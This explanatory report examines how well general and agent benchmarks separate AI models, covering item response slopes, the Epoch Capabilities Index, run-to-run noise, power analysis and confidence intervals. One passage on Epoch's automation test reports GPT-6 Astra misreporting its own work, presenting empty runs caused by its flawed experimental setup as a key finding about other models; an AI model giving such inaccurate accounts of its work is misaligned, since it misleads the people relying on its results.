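Comparable settings are the hardest of these conditions to meet. Teams can submit the same model to Terminal-Bench 2.0 with different harnesses, and Epoch AI's leaderboard lists only each model's best result. The best of ten results tends to be higher than the best of two, so a model that many teams submit gets an advantage unrelated to its ability. Scores in a developer's announcement have a different weakness, because the developer chooses the benchmarks, the rival models and often the settings.

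### Current models on both kinds of test

In November 2026, several leading models had scores on both a general benchmark and an agent benchmark. The general benchmark is Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues' set of 544 questions that most people find easy. The agent benchmark is GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis made with 14 specialist data companies. It has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, finance and software engineering. The GDPx scores below come from *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

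| Models compared | Benchmark | Kind | Tasks | Scores | Gap (points) | Gap (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon | Humanity's First Exam | General | 544 | 97.8%, 95.6% | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon | GDPx | Agent | 206 | 19.3%, 10.9% | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | Humanity's First Exam | General | 544 | 97.8%, 91.2% | 6.6 | 4 to 5 |
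| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | GDPx | Agent | 206 | 19.3%, 12% | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | GDPx | Agent | 206 | 19.3%, 16.4% | 2.9 | 0.8 |

(The standard errors for GDPx assume a mark of 0 or 1 on each task. The one for Opus 5.5 on Humanity's First Exam is a rough estimate from the number of questions.)

Astra and Carbon are first and fifth on both leaderboards. In points, the gap between them is almost four times as wide on GDPx as on Humanity's First Exam, but in standard errors it is only about a quarter wider. The general benchmark separates Astra and Opus 5.5 at least twice as clearly as the agent benchmark does, and GDPx doesn't separate the top two models at all. The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues, with its default exponent, also puts the two benchmarks fairly close together, at 0.84 for Humanity's First Exam (high saturation) and 0.67 for GDPx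 (moderate).

These scores aren't perfectly matched either. Safety systems blocked some of Opus 5.5's answers on Humanity's First Exam, and Kan and colleagues warn that such systems also lower the overall GDPx scores of Astra and Fable. The firm therefore publishes a second leaderboard that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment and gives partial credit in law and finance. Kan and colleagues think either leaderboard is defensible, because a refusal makes a model less useful but not less capable. As testers retire older general benchmarks, matched scores on them are also becoming scarcer.

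The most recent comparison with more benchmarks is in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which covers five models. Anthropic chose both the benchmarks and the rival models.

| Benchmark | Kind | Tasks | Range of scores | Gap (points) | Gap (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU | General | about 14,000 | 89.5–91.8% | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | General | 120 | 13.6–68.8% | 55.2 | 10.5 |
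| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Agent | 89 | 51.0–65.4% | 14.4 | 2.0 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | Agent | 114 | within 1.3 points | 1.3 | under 1 |

(MMMLU repeats its questions in several languages, and the table counts each question once.)

Both general benchmarks separate the best and worst of these five models more clearly than either agent benchmark. The gap in points is six times as wide on Terminal-Bench as on MMMLU, but MMMLU has about 160 times as many questions, which makes its standard error much smaller. Even if related questions tripled that standard error, as they did on DROP, MMMLU's gap would still be 2.2 standard errors, slightly more than Terminal-Bench's. Repeated runs would make the agent benchmarks' standard errors somewhat smaller than those in the table, but probably not enough to change the order.

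Agent benchmarks do better when compared by how much each task contributes. A gap measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the number of tasks, so squaring the gap and dividing by the number of tasks gives a rough measure of evidence per task. By this measure, a Terminal-Bench task provides about as much evidence as 14 MMMLU questions, and a GDPx task provides about as much as four questions from Humanity's First Exam when the models are Astra and Carbon. But a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a general benchmark, provides more evidence than a task or question from any of these four.

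### Item response curves

Item response theory, which researchers developed for educational testing, helps to explain why one task can provide more evidence than another. It models the chance $P$ that a test-taker with ability $\theta$ succeeds at a task:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}$$

The difficulty $b$ is the ability at which half the attempts succeed. The slope $a$ sets how sharply success rises with ability around that point. The curve of success rate against ability is S-shaped, flat near 0% and 100% and steepest at 50%.

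The formula is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a(\theta-b)$$

If two models with abilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ attempt the same task, their log-odds of success differ by $a(\theta_1-\theta_2)$. The task's difficulty cancels out, so making the task harder or easier changes the gap in percentage points but not in log-odds.

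Suppose two models score 98% and 96% on one benchmark, and 60% and 43% on another. The first gap is 2 points and the second is 17, yet they are nearly the same distance in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{0.98}{0.02} - \ln\frac{0.96}{0.04} = 3.89 - 3.18 = 0.71$$

$$\ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} - \ln\frac{0.43}{0.57} = 0.41 - (-0.28) = 0.69$$

The second benchmark is better at detecting that distance. With 500 tasks each, the gap is 1.9 standard errors on the first benchmark and 5.5 on the second.

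The reason is that a task carries less information about ability when nearly every attempt succeeds. A small change in ability changes $P$ at a rate of $aP(1-P)$, and the variance of a single mark is $P(1-P)$. Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives the information in one task:

$$I = \frac{[aP(1-P)]^2}{P(1-P)} = a^2P(1-P)$$

A task with slope $a$ provides $0.25a^2$ of information at a success rate of 50%, but only $0.029a^2$ at 97%. It therefore takes about 8.6 tasks at 97% to match one task at 50% with the same slope. A single task at 97% could also match it if it were 2.9 times as steep, because information grows with the square of the slope.

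The claim that agent benchmarks separate models more could therefore mean that agent tasks have steeper slopes, so that a given difference in ability makes a bigger difference to success. It could also mean that the tasks have ordinary slopes but a difficulty better suited to today's models. In that case, general questions of the right difficulty would work just as well, and the advantage would disappear once models got good at the agent tasks.

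### What the matched scores suggest

The log-odds gap between Astra and Carbon is 0.72 on Humanity's First Exam and 0.67 on GDPx, the agent benchmark. In percentage points, the gap is almost four times as wide on GDPx because the models score around 15% there and around 97% on Humanity's First Exam. On these figures, GDPx separates the models more only because it is harder, not because it has a steeper slope.

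This is only one pair, and the log-odds gaps have standard errors of roughly 0.4 and 0.3, so the data would also fit slopes that differ by a factor of two or more. The other pair doesn't support the idea that agent tasks have steeper slopes, because Astra's log-odds lead over Opus 5.5 is 1.46 on the general exam and 0.56 on GDPx. Counting the blocked responses as correct reduces the lead on the general exam only to about 1.24.

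GDPx isn't at the ideal difficulty either. Kan and colleagues present its low scores as a strength because they leave room to tell future models apart. But low scores make current models harder to tell apart, because a task with a 15% success rate provides only about half as much information as one at 50%. If Astra and Carbon had the same log-odds gap but scored around 50%, the gap would be 3.4 standard errors instead of 2.4.

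In the February scores, the range on Terminal-Bench is 0.60 in log-odds, about twice the 0.27 on MMMLU, but much of the 0.60 could be noise. It is only 2.0 standard errors, and five equally good models would show a range of about 1.6 standard errors by chance alone. If the gap between the two benchmarks is real, difficulty can't account for all of the difference in evidence per task.

A video game gives a cleaner test of difficulty because the task can get harder while nearly everything else stays the same. Epoch AI had models play the strategy game Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen, with no human help. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best models won over 90% of runs at the base difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, Astra won 17%, and the other models won almost none. The base difficulty therefore barely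 separates the best models, while the hardest separates two of them from the rest but barely separates the rest from each other. Both versions take a long time to play, so length alone doesn't produce a useful spread of scores.

If difficulty matters most, some agent benchmarks should have stopped separating the leaders, and several have:

- On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a desktop computer, eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* relays OpenAI's figures of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. An unpaired test would need about 2,700 tasks to detect a gap that small.
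- Kan and colleagues call Terminal-Bench 4.0, a successor of Terminal-Bench 2.0, saturated.
- GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which leaves no room for a better model to show an advantage.

Hard general benchmarks can still produce very large gaps. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, the same three models were 2.6 points apart on one physics benchmark, the corrected PHYBench, and 32.9 points apart on another, the corrected CritPt. Difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because the gaps in log-odds are 0.26 and 1.76. CritPt either has a much steeper slope or measures something that PHYBench doesn't. General benchmarks can differ from one another in this respect far more than Humanity's First Exam differs from GDPx.

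Users have noticed something similar. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz judges that Claude Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but is worth using for difficult, complex or long tasks. One would expect this if both models succeed at nearly all ordinary tasks. GDPx offers only weak support, since Fable leads Opus there by 4.4 points, or 1.3 standard errors.

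### Slopes from the Epoch Capabilities Index

A better way to compare slopes is to fit curves to many models and benchmarks at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It applies the item response formula to a benchmark's average score instead of to single tasks. Each model gets one capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. Models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap to connect them.

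The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a continuously updated version of this work, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 general and agent benchmarks in the current fit. Before fitting, Epoch rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero and the highest achievable score counts as one. This adjustment can be large when a benchmark contains errors, because they can lower the highest achievable score. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the problems in its lower three tiers and 40% of those in Tier 4.

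Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, has a slope of 0.21. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and is closer to an agent benchmark, because the model writes machine-learning code and can revise it after seeing the results. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

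Other figures give two more slopes. One comes from *A benchmark is a sensor*, which uses the same curve to convert a benchmark score back into an ECI score. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a score of 50% corresponds to an ECI of 161.6 and a score of 95% to 176. The log-odds rise by 2.94 over those 14.4 points, so the slope is 0.20.

The other is for OSWorld 2.0, where OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference of 0.32 in log-odds. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave the two models ECI scores of 166 and 162, so the slope is about 0.08 log-odds per ECI point.

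| Benchmark | Kind | Slope per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | General | 0.21 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | General | 0.20 |
| WeirdML | Close to an agent benchmark | 0.08 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Agent | about 0.08 |

The slopes of the two general benchmarks are more than twice as steep as those of the agent benchmarks. Four benchmarks are too few to establish a rule, and the slope for OSWorld 2.0 is based on only two models. If those models were 2 ECI points apart instead of 4, the slope would be 0.16. But these results give no evidence that agent benchmarks are steeper. A proper test would compare the slopes of all 59 benchmarks, which should be possible because Epoch's code is public.

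This is surprising at first, because compounding over many steps should make tasks steeper. In the previous section's example, the models with 99% and 98% accuracy per step differ by 0.70 in log-odds on one step and by 1.11 on a 69-step task.

The likely explanation is that a benchmark's slope also depends on how much its tasks vary in difficulty, as Ho and colleagues point out. Suppose one model is 0.7 ahead of another in ability, and every task has a slope of 1. If all the tasks have the same difficulty and the weaker model scores 50%, the stronger one scores 67%. If instead half the tasks are very easy (a difficulty 3 below the weaker model's ability) and half are very hard (3 above it), the weaker model still scores 50%, but the stronger one scores only 53%. Each task still has a slope of 1, but the tasks are now too easy or too hard to separate the two models well.

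Agent benchmarks may be especially prone to this. *BRIDGE* (2026) fitted item response curves to several benchmarks and found that a task's difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need to complete it. Going from ten minutes to twenty therefore adds about as much difficulty as going from four hours to eight. A benchmark with both ten-minute and day-long tasks covers a very wide range of difficulty, so its overall slope will be shallow. The finding also suggests that making tasks longer largely makes them harder.

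A benchmark with a shallow slope stays useful over a wider range of models. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a tradeoff between this range and precision. With 1,000 questions of equal difficulty, a benchmark is very precise for models near that level and of little use for others. Spreading out the difficulty covers more models but leaves fewer questions at each level. Precision also depends on how closely real scores follow the curve. A score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 is estimated to determine a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4. The post warns against relying on the exact curves, since they assume the same amount of noise at every score. Even so, a general benchmark of the right difficulty can be very precise.

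There are two reasons for caution about the fitted slopes. First, new, very hard benchmarks have few scores on the steep part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think this leads the statistical model to overestimate these benchmarks' difficulty, and it probably makes their slopes uncertain too. Second, the ECI measures slope against general capability. If agent tasks depend partly on some other ability, a benchmark could separate models sharply on that ability and still have a shallow slope on this scale.

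### A partly separate ability

The item response model uses a single number to represent each AI model's ability. If that were enough, the stronger AI model would have the higher expected score on every benchmark. A steep slope could widen the score gap between AI models of different ability, but it couldn't create a gap between equally able ones or put the weaker one ahead. Such gaps and reversals, when too large to be noise, are therefore evidence that agent benchmarks also measure something else.

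There are some signs of this. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee found that it led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the ECI but trailed it by 164 to 167 on a version of the index for software engineering. In October, the top five models on the ECI, as listed by Mantell and Stewart, were within 3 points of one another. Even on a benchmark of ideal difficulty, a 3-point difference would produce a gap of at most 6 percentage points with a slope of 0.08, or 16 with a slope of 0.21.

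Much larger gaps do occur between models with similar ECI scores. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* gives Fable 5 a 2-point lead over GPT-5.5 Pro on the ECI, and scores of 80.3% and 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. If SWE-bench Pro had ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, a 2-point ECI lead would produce a gap of about 10 points. But ECI scores have margins of error, and at the same slope, a true lead of 5 points would account for the whole SWE-bench Pro gap.

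Ho and colleagues looked for such departures by comparing each score in their data with the one their statistical model predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, where models identify places from pictures, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The team calls this weak evidence that the companies optimize their models for different things.

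Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted sums of the benchmark scores that capture the most variation between models. The first sum captured about half the variation. It gave every benchmark a positive weight, so a model that scores high on it tends to do well on all of them. The weights were 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, an agent benchmark, and 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a general one.

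The second component is uncorrelated with the first and looks much more like a divide between kinds of benchmark. These were its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | 0.35 |
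| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |

All four benchmarks with positive weights are agent benchmarks, and all three with negative weights are general benchmarks. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Claude models and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI models, which is why the title refers to "Claudiness". If a Claude model and an OpenAI model had equal general capability, their scores on these agent benchmarks would therefore tend to differ more than the first component alone would predict.

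But the component may not be real. Its size was only borderline compared with components found in random data of the same shape. Many of the models had not taken every test, so the analysis filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which could have created or hidden patterns. SWE-bench Verified, a typical agent benchmark, also did not have a large weight in the component. Even if the component is real, "skill at using computers and weakness at vision and mathematics" is a narrower description than "agent ability", and it may only reflect what Anthropic chose to train for.

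General capability also predicts agent performance very well across a broad range of models. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons, which come from software tasks. The capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and GPQA Diamond scores alone explained 75%. Both figures cover older and newer models together, and almost every ability improves from one generation to the next, so the figures can hide differences between models released in the same month.

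### Epoch's test on its own work

The most striking recent gap between two leading models comes from Epoch AI's tests of AI models on its own work. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. Mantell and Stewart report that each model had its own workspace and Google account, received about the same context as a new employee, and attempted each task once without human help.

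In Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), *We tried to automate Epoch*, graders judged models' work by the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's. A model's score is the share of criteria its work met, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Because models get partial credit, the scores avoid the all-or-nothing effect of most agent benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place at 65%.

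Some of the failures involved a kind of judgment that few general benchmarks test. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty runs as a key finding about the models instead of recognizing that its own setup had caused them.

In November, Hong reported results for the two companies' newer models, which roughly tie at the top of the ECI. GPT-6.2 Astra again scored 65% when graded by hand, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. If the models really have equal general capability, neither slope nor difficulty can explain that gap, so it must come from a separate ability, the test setup, or chance.

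Chance is hard to rule out with so few tasks. If the November test also had 11 tasks, and Fable's lead varied across them with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average lead would be $20/\sqrt{11}$, or 6 points, and the 17-point gap would be 2.8 standard errors. With a standard deviation of 40 points, the gap would be 1.4 standard errors. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task in October because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing it makes sense for tracking what remains to be automated, but it also keeps scores away from the ceiling, where gaps would be smaller.

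The order reverses on GDPx, where Astra leads Fable by 2.9 points. That lead is less than one standard error, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. But both benchmarks consist of long professional tasks, and a single ability shared by all agent work would not by itself explain why Fable is 17 points ahead on one and level or slightly behind on the other.

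## How many tasks and runs it takes to trust a gap

A gap such as Claude Fable 5.2's 17-point lead on Epoch's own work could come from two kinds of luck. A different set of tasks might have suited the other model better, and either model might have scored differently on a second run of the same tasks. Repeating the runs reduces only the second kind of luck, so testers need to estimate the two separately.

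### Luck in the tasks and luck in the runs

Suppose a test has $n$ tasks and an agent goes through the whole test $K$ times. Each pass through the test is a run, so the agent makes $K$ attempts at every task. If its chance of success on task $i$ is $p_i$, the variance of its score is

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\text{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{K}\right]$$

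The task term, $\text{Var}(p_i)$, measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty. These differences make the score depend on which tasks are in the test. The run term measures how much results vary between attempts at the same task. Miller points out that averaging over more runs shrinks only the run term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

For example, an agent might succeed 20% of the time on half of a test's 66 tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average score of 50%. Every $p_i$ is 0.3 away from that average, so the task term is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.16 on every task. With one run per task, the standard error is $\sqrt{(0.09 + 0.16)/66}$, or 6.2 points.

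| Runs | Standard error, for tasks of this kind (points) | Standard error, for exactly these 66 tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | 3.7 | 0 |

With one run, the two terms add up to 0.25, which equals $s(1-s)$ in the simpler formula for a score of 50%. More runs reduce the error at first, but it never falls below 3.7 points because the test still has only 66 tasks.

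The last column leaves out the task term. It applies when people care only about these particular tasks. Wang's examples are a driving test with published questions and a list of important open problems. A company choosing an agent to do 66 specific jobs is in the same position. Most leaderboard readers want to know how a model will do on other tasks, so they need both terms.

Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent, so the standard error should come from each task's average score. With five attempts at each of 66 tasks, this gives a standard error of 4.3 points. Treating the attempts as 330 independent results, a common mistake, gives only 2.8 points. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, can also account for repeated attempts.

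Another mistake is to report only how much the score varies between runs. Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench for this. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared training data for agents by running the resulting models three times on tests of 89 to 100 tasks, and reported standard errors "across trials". One model scored 32.3% on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with a reported standard error of 1.8 points. If that figure covers only variation between runs, the formula gives a standard error of about 3.9 points when variation from the choice of tasks is included.

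### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured run-to-run variation on an agent benchmark in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral 2), each with two harnesses and two temperature settings. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, the small unit of text it writes at each step. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

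The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. If a developer runs an old and a new agent once each and the new one scores 2 points higher, the difference may therefore be due to chance.

Attempts usually diverged within the first few percent of their text. For example, two attempts by Qwen3-32B to add a method to the web framework Django were identical for the first 93 tokens. The model then searched a single file in one attempt and put the new code in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

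Both attempts used a temperature of 0, at which a model should always choose the most likely token and so repeat itself exactly. In practice, rounding differences in the software and hardware that run the model can change a token, which can then change everything after it. At temperature 0, the standard deviation between runs was still 1.0 to 1.8 points. The setting also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score with one harness from 31.4% to 20.4%.

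Even if temperature 0 did make every run identical, it might not make the score more trustworthy. Miller warns that it can move variance from the run term to the task term. In the 66-task example, suppose temperature 0 made the agent always fail the tasks it used to pass 20% of the time and always pass the others. Its score would still be 50%. The run term would fall to zero, but the task term would rise from 0.09 to 0.25, and the standard error would be 6.2 points no matter how many runs the tester made.

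The study also indicates how large the two terms are on a real benchmark. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% with its better harness. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times (its pass^5), so the outcome of more than a third of the tasks depended on the attempt. The standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, and the standard error of a single run, including the choice of tasks, is 2.1 points. Variation between runs therefore accounts for about half of the variance, and the choice of tasks would leave a standard error of 1.5 points even with unlimited runs.

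### How many runs are enough

A power analysis estimates how much testing it takes to detect a gap of a given size. By convention, the test should have an 80% chance of finding a real gap of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the true gap is $\Delta$, each agent needs

$$N = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

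runs. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 9 runs per agent. A 1-point gap takes about 36, because halving the gap quadruples the number of runs, while a 5-point gap takes only 2. The number of runs depends as much on the standard deviation as on the gap, and across the standard deviations they observed, a 1-point gap could take 8 to 51 runs.

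Running 500 tasks 36 times takes 18,000 attempts per agent, and the result holds only for those 500 tasks because this $\sigma$ leaves out the task term. If attempts were equally noisy on a 66-task test, a 2-point gap would take about 67 runs instead of the 9 needed on 500 tasks, so the total number of attempts would be about the same.

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) does a similar calculation for software that automatically improves agents without retraining the model. Such software rewrites an agent's prompts, stored notes or harness, tests the new versions and keeps those that score higher. In the 171 results the paper collects from nine others, the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and the middle half of the leads ran from 1.2 to 6.6 points. None of the results came with an estimate of the noise.

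The table shows how many runs of each method it would take to detect gaps of those sizes. The four benchmarks cover spreadsheet editing, questions about US Treasury documents, simulated household tasks and command-line work.

| Benchmark | 1.2-point gap | 3.4-point gap | 6.6-point gap | 3.4-point gap, testing each finished agent many times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
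| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 181 | 23 | 6 | 3 |

In each run, the improvement method starts from scratch and produces a new agent, which then takes the test. These agents can differ in real ability, so the figures include variation between agents as well as noise in the test. The last column shows what remains after repeated testing has averaged out the test noise. On ALFWorld the number falls only from 19 to 9, because the method produces agents of uneven quality. On Terminal-Bench it falls from 23 to 3, so most of the noise there comes from the test.

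Someone comparing two finished agents can ignore variation in the improvement method, but on Terminal-Bench this barely reduces the number of runs needed. The standard deviation between test runs was typically 3.5 to 4.0 points on the 53 tasks Zeng and colleagues used for testing, so detecting a 3.4-point gap still takes 17 to 22 runs of each agent.

Noise also inflates the score of the top-scoring agent. When Zeng and colleagues followed two of the methods on Terminal-Bench, the scores the software recorded for its chosen versions rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. Careful retesting of the same versions on the same tasks found changes between +0.4 and −3.2 points. The software had mostly kept versions that had scored well by luck. A tester who tries many agents once each and reports the best score has the same problem.

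A team that cares about only one task may need even more runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. The typical variation within one pairing was larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages. When they compared pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that ranking the agents reliably would take about 39 to 113 runs of each. Keeping the best of three runs that followed the rules still reliably gave a better program.

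### Comparing agents task by task

A paired comparison averages the differences between two agents' results on each task, so the difficulty that both face cancels out. The variance of the gap becomes

$$\text{Var}(\text{gap}) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\text{Var}(p_{A,i} - p_{B,i}) + \frac{\text{mean}\big(p_{A,i}(1-p_{A,i})\big) + \text{mean}\big(p_{B,i}(1-p_{B,i})\big)}{K}\right]$$

The task term now measures how much the gap between the two agents varies from task to task. If A beats B by the same amount on every task, the term is zero, however much the tasks differ in difficulty.

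Pairing can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose both agents have roughly the 20% and 80% success rates of the earlier example, and the true gap is 10 points. Without pairing, no number of runs on tasks of this kind gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap, because that requires a standard error of 3.6 points and the standard error of the difference never falls below 5.2. With pairing, four runs are enough if the gap is the same on every task, and eight are enough if it varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points.

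Pairing and repeated runs work best together, because each removes noise that the other leaves. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. For two models scoring near 50%, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Pairing or averaging over many runs alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

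Pairing helps more when the agents are similar and less when they are good at different things. When Wang compared two versions of a model trained from the same starting point, the noise from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of the noise from runs. For separately trained models on MATH-500, it was usually less than half, which is still a large reduction.

Readers who have only the published averages can use a rule of thumb that Wang drew from over 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference from single runs is about the same as that of one model's score. The unpaired formula gives a standard error about 1.4 times as large.

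The same reasoning gives the number of tasks a new benchmark needs. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions if there is no run noise, difficulty is evenly spread and the models' success rates have a correlation of 0.5. The correct number is about 730, because the variance of the difference under those assumptions is 1/12, not 1/9. With only one attempt per question, run noise raises the number to about 3,600, far more than most agent benchmarks have.

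### Very small tests

The standard 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable with only a few dozen tasks. If an agent passes all 20 tasks of a test, for example, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if its true success rate were certainly 100%.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked the usual formula for confidence intervals on simulated tests whose true success rates they knew. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this formula when there are many tasks. With 100 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Intervals from bootstrapping, a resampling method that some leaderboards use, also contained the true rate too rarely.

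One replacement is the Wilson interval. For a score of $s$ on $n$ tasks, with $z = 1.96$, it runs between the two values of

$$\frac{s + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{s(1-s)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 20 passes out of 20, this gives a range of 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval, calculated by first treating every true success rate as equally likely and then updating on the results, gives almost the same range. Bowyer and colleagues favour the Bayesian approach for more complicated cases, such as paired comparisons and groups of related tasks. It also gives the probability that one agent is better than the other, which buyers often want to know.

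The choice of confidence interval formula matters most when the test has very few tasks or the score is near 0% or 100%. For a score of 52% on 66 tasks, the usual formula gives an interval of 39% to 64%, and the Wilson formula gives 40% to 63%. Both intervals are wide because the test has only 66 tasks.

The ordinary statistics apply to a small agent benchmark once models pass some of its tasks and fail others. Some people accept small agent benchmarks because nobody can pass the tasks by guessing. Wang agrees that a single success would be enough if the task were an important open problem, but such successes are very rare, so a test made of these problems usually wouldn't show which of two models is better.

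### Two agents at 52% and 47%

Suppose agent A passes 52% of a 66-task test and agent B passes 47%, in one run each. That is 34 tasks against 31.

The totals alone give a gap of 4.5 points with a standard error of 8.7. The 95% interval runs from a 12-point lead for B to a 22-point lead for A.

Comparing the agents task by task doesn't make the gap more trustworthy, because a paired test counts only the tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. The best case for A is that it passed every task B passed and three more. If the agents were equally good, a 3–0 split in either direction would occur by chance one time in four. In a more realistic case, A alone might pass 12 tasks and B alone 9, and a split at least that uneven would be even more likely to occur by chance.

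Applying Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method to the totals gives about a 70% chance that A is better. If the agents cost the same and nothing else separates them, choosing A is sensible. The result doesn't justify paying much more for A or announcing that it is the better agent.

The number of tasks and runs needed to say more depends on the question. Each design in the table has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points, assuming that attempts are as noisy as in the earlier example and that the gap varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points.

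| Question | Tasks | Runs per agent | Attempts, both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is A better on these 66 tasks? | 66 | 16 | 2,112 |
| Is A better on tasks of this kind? | 327 | 5 | 3,270 |
| Is A better on tasks of this kind? | 1,131 | 1 | 2,262 |

The original 66 tasks are too few to answer the broader question, however many times they are run. The standard error would never fall below 2.5 points, and it has to be 1.8. An attempt at a new task reduces the standard error more than another run of an old one, but someone has to write and check the new tasks.

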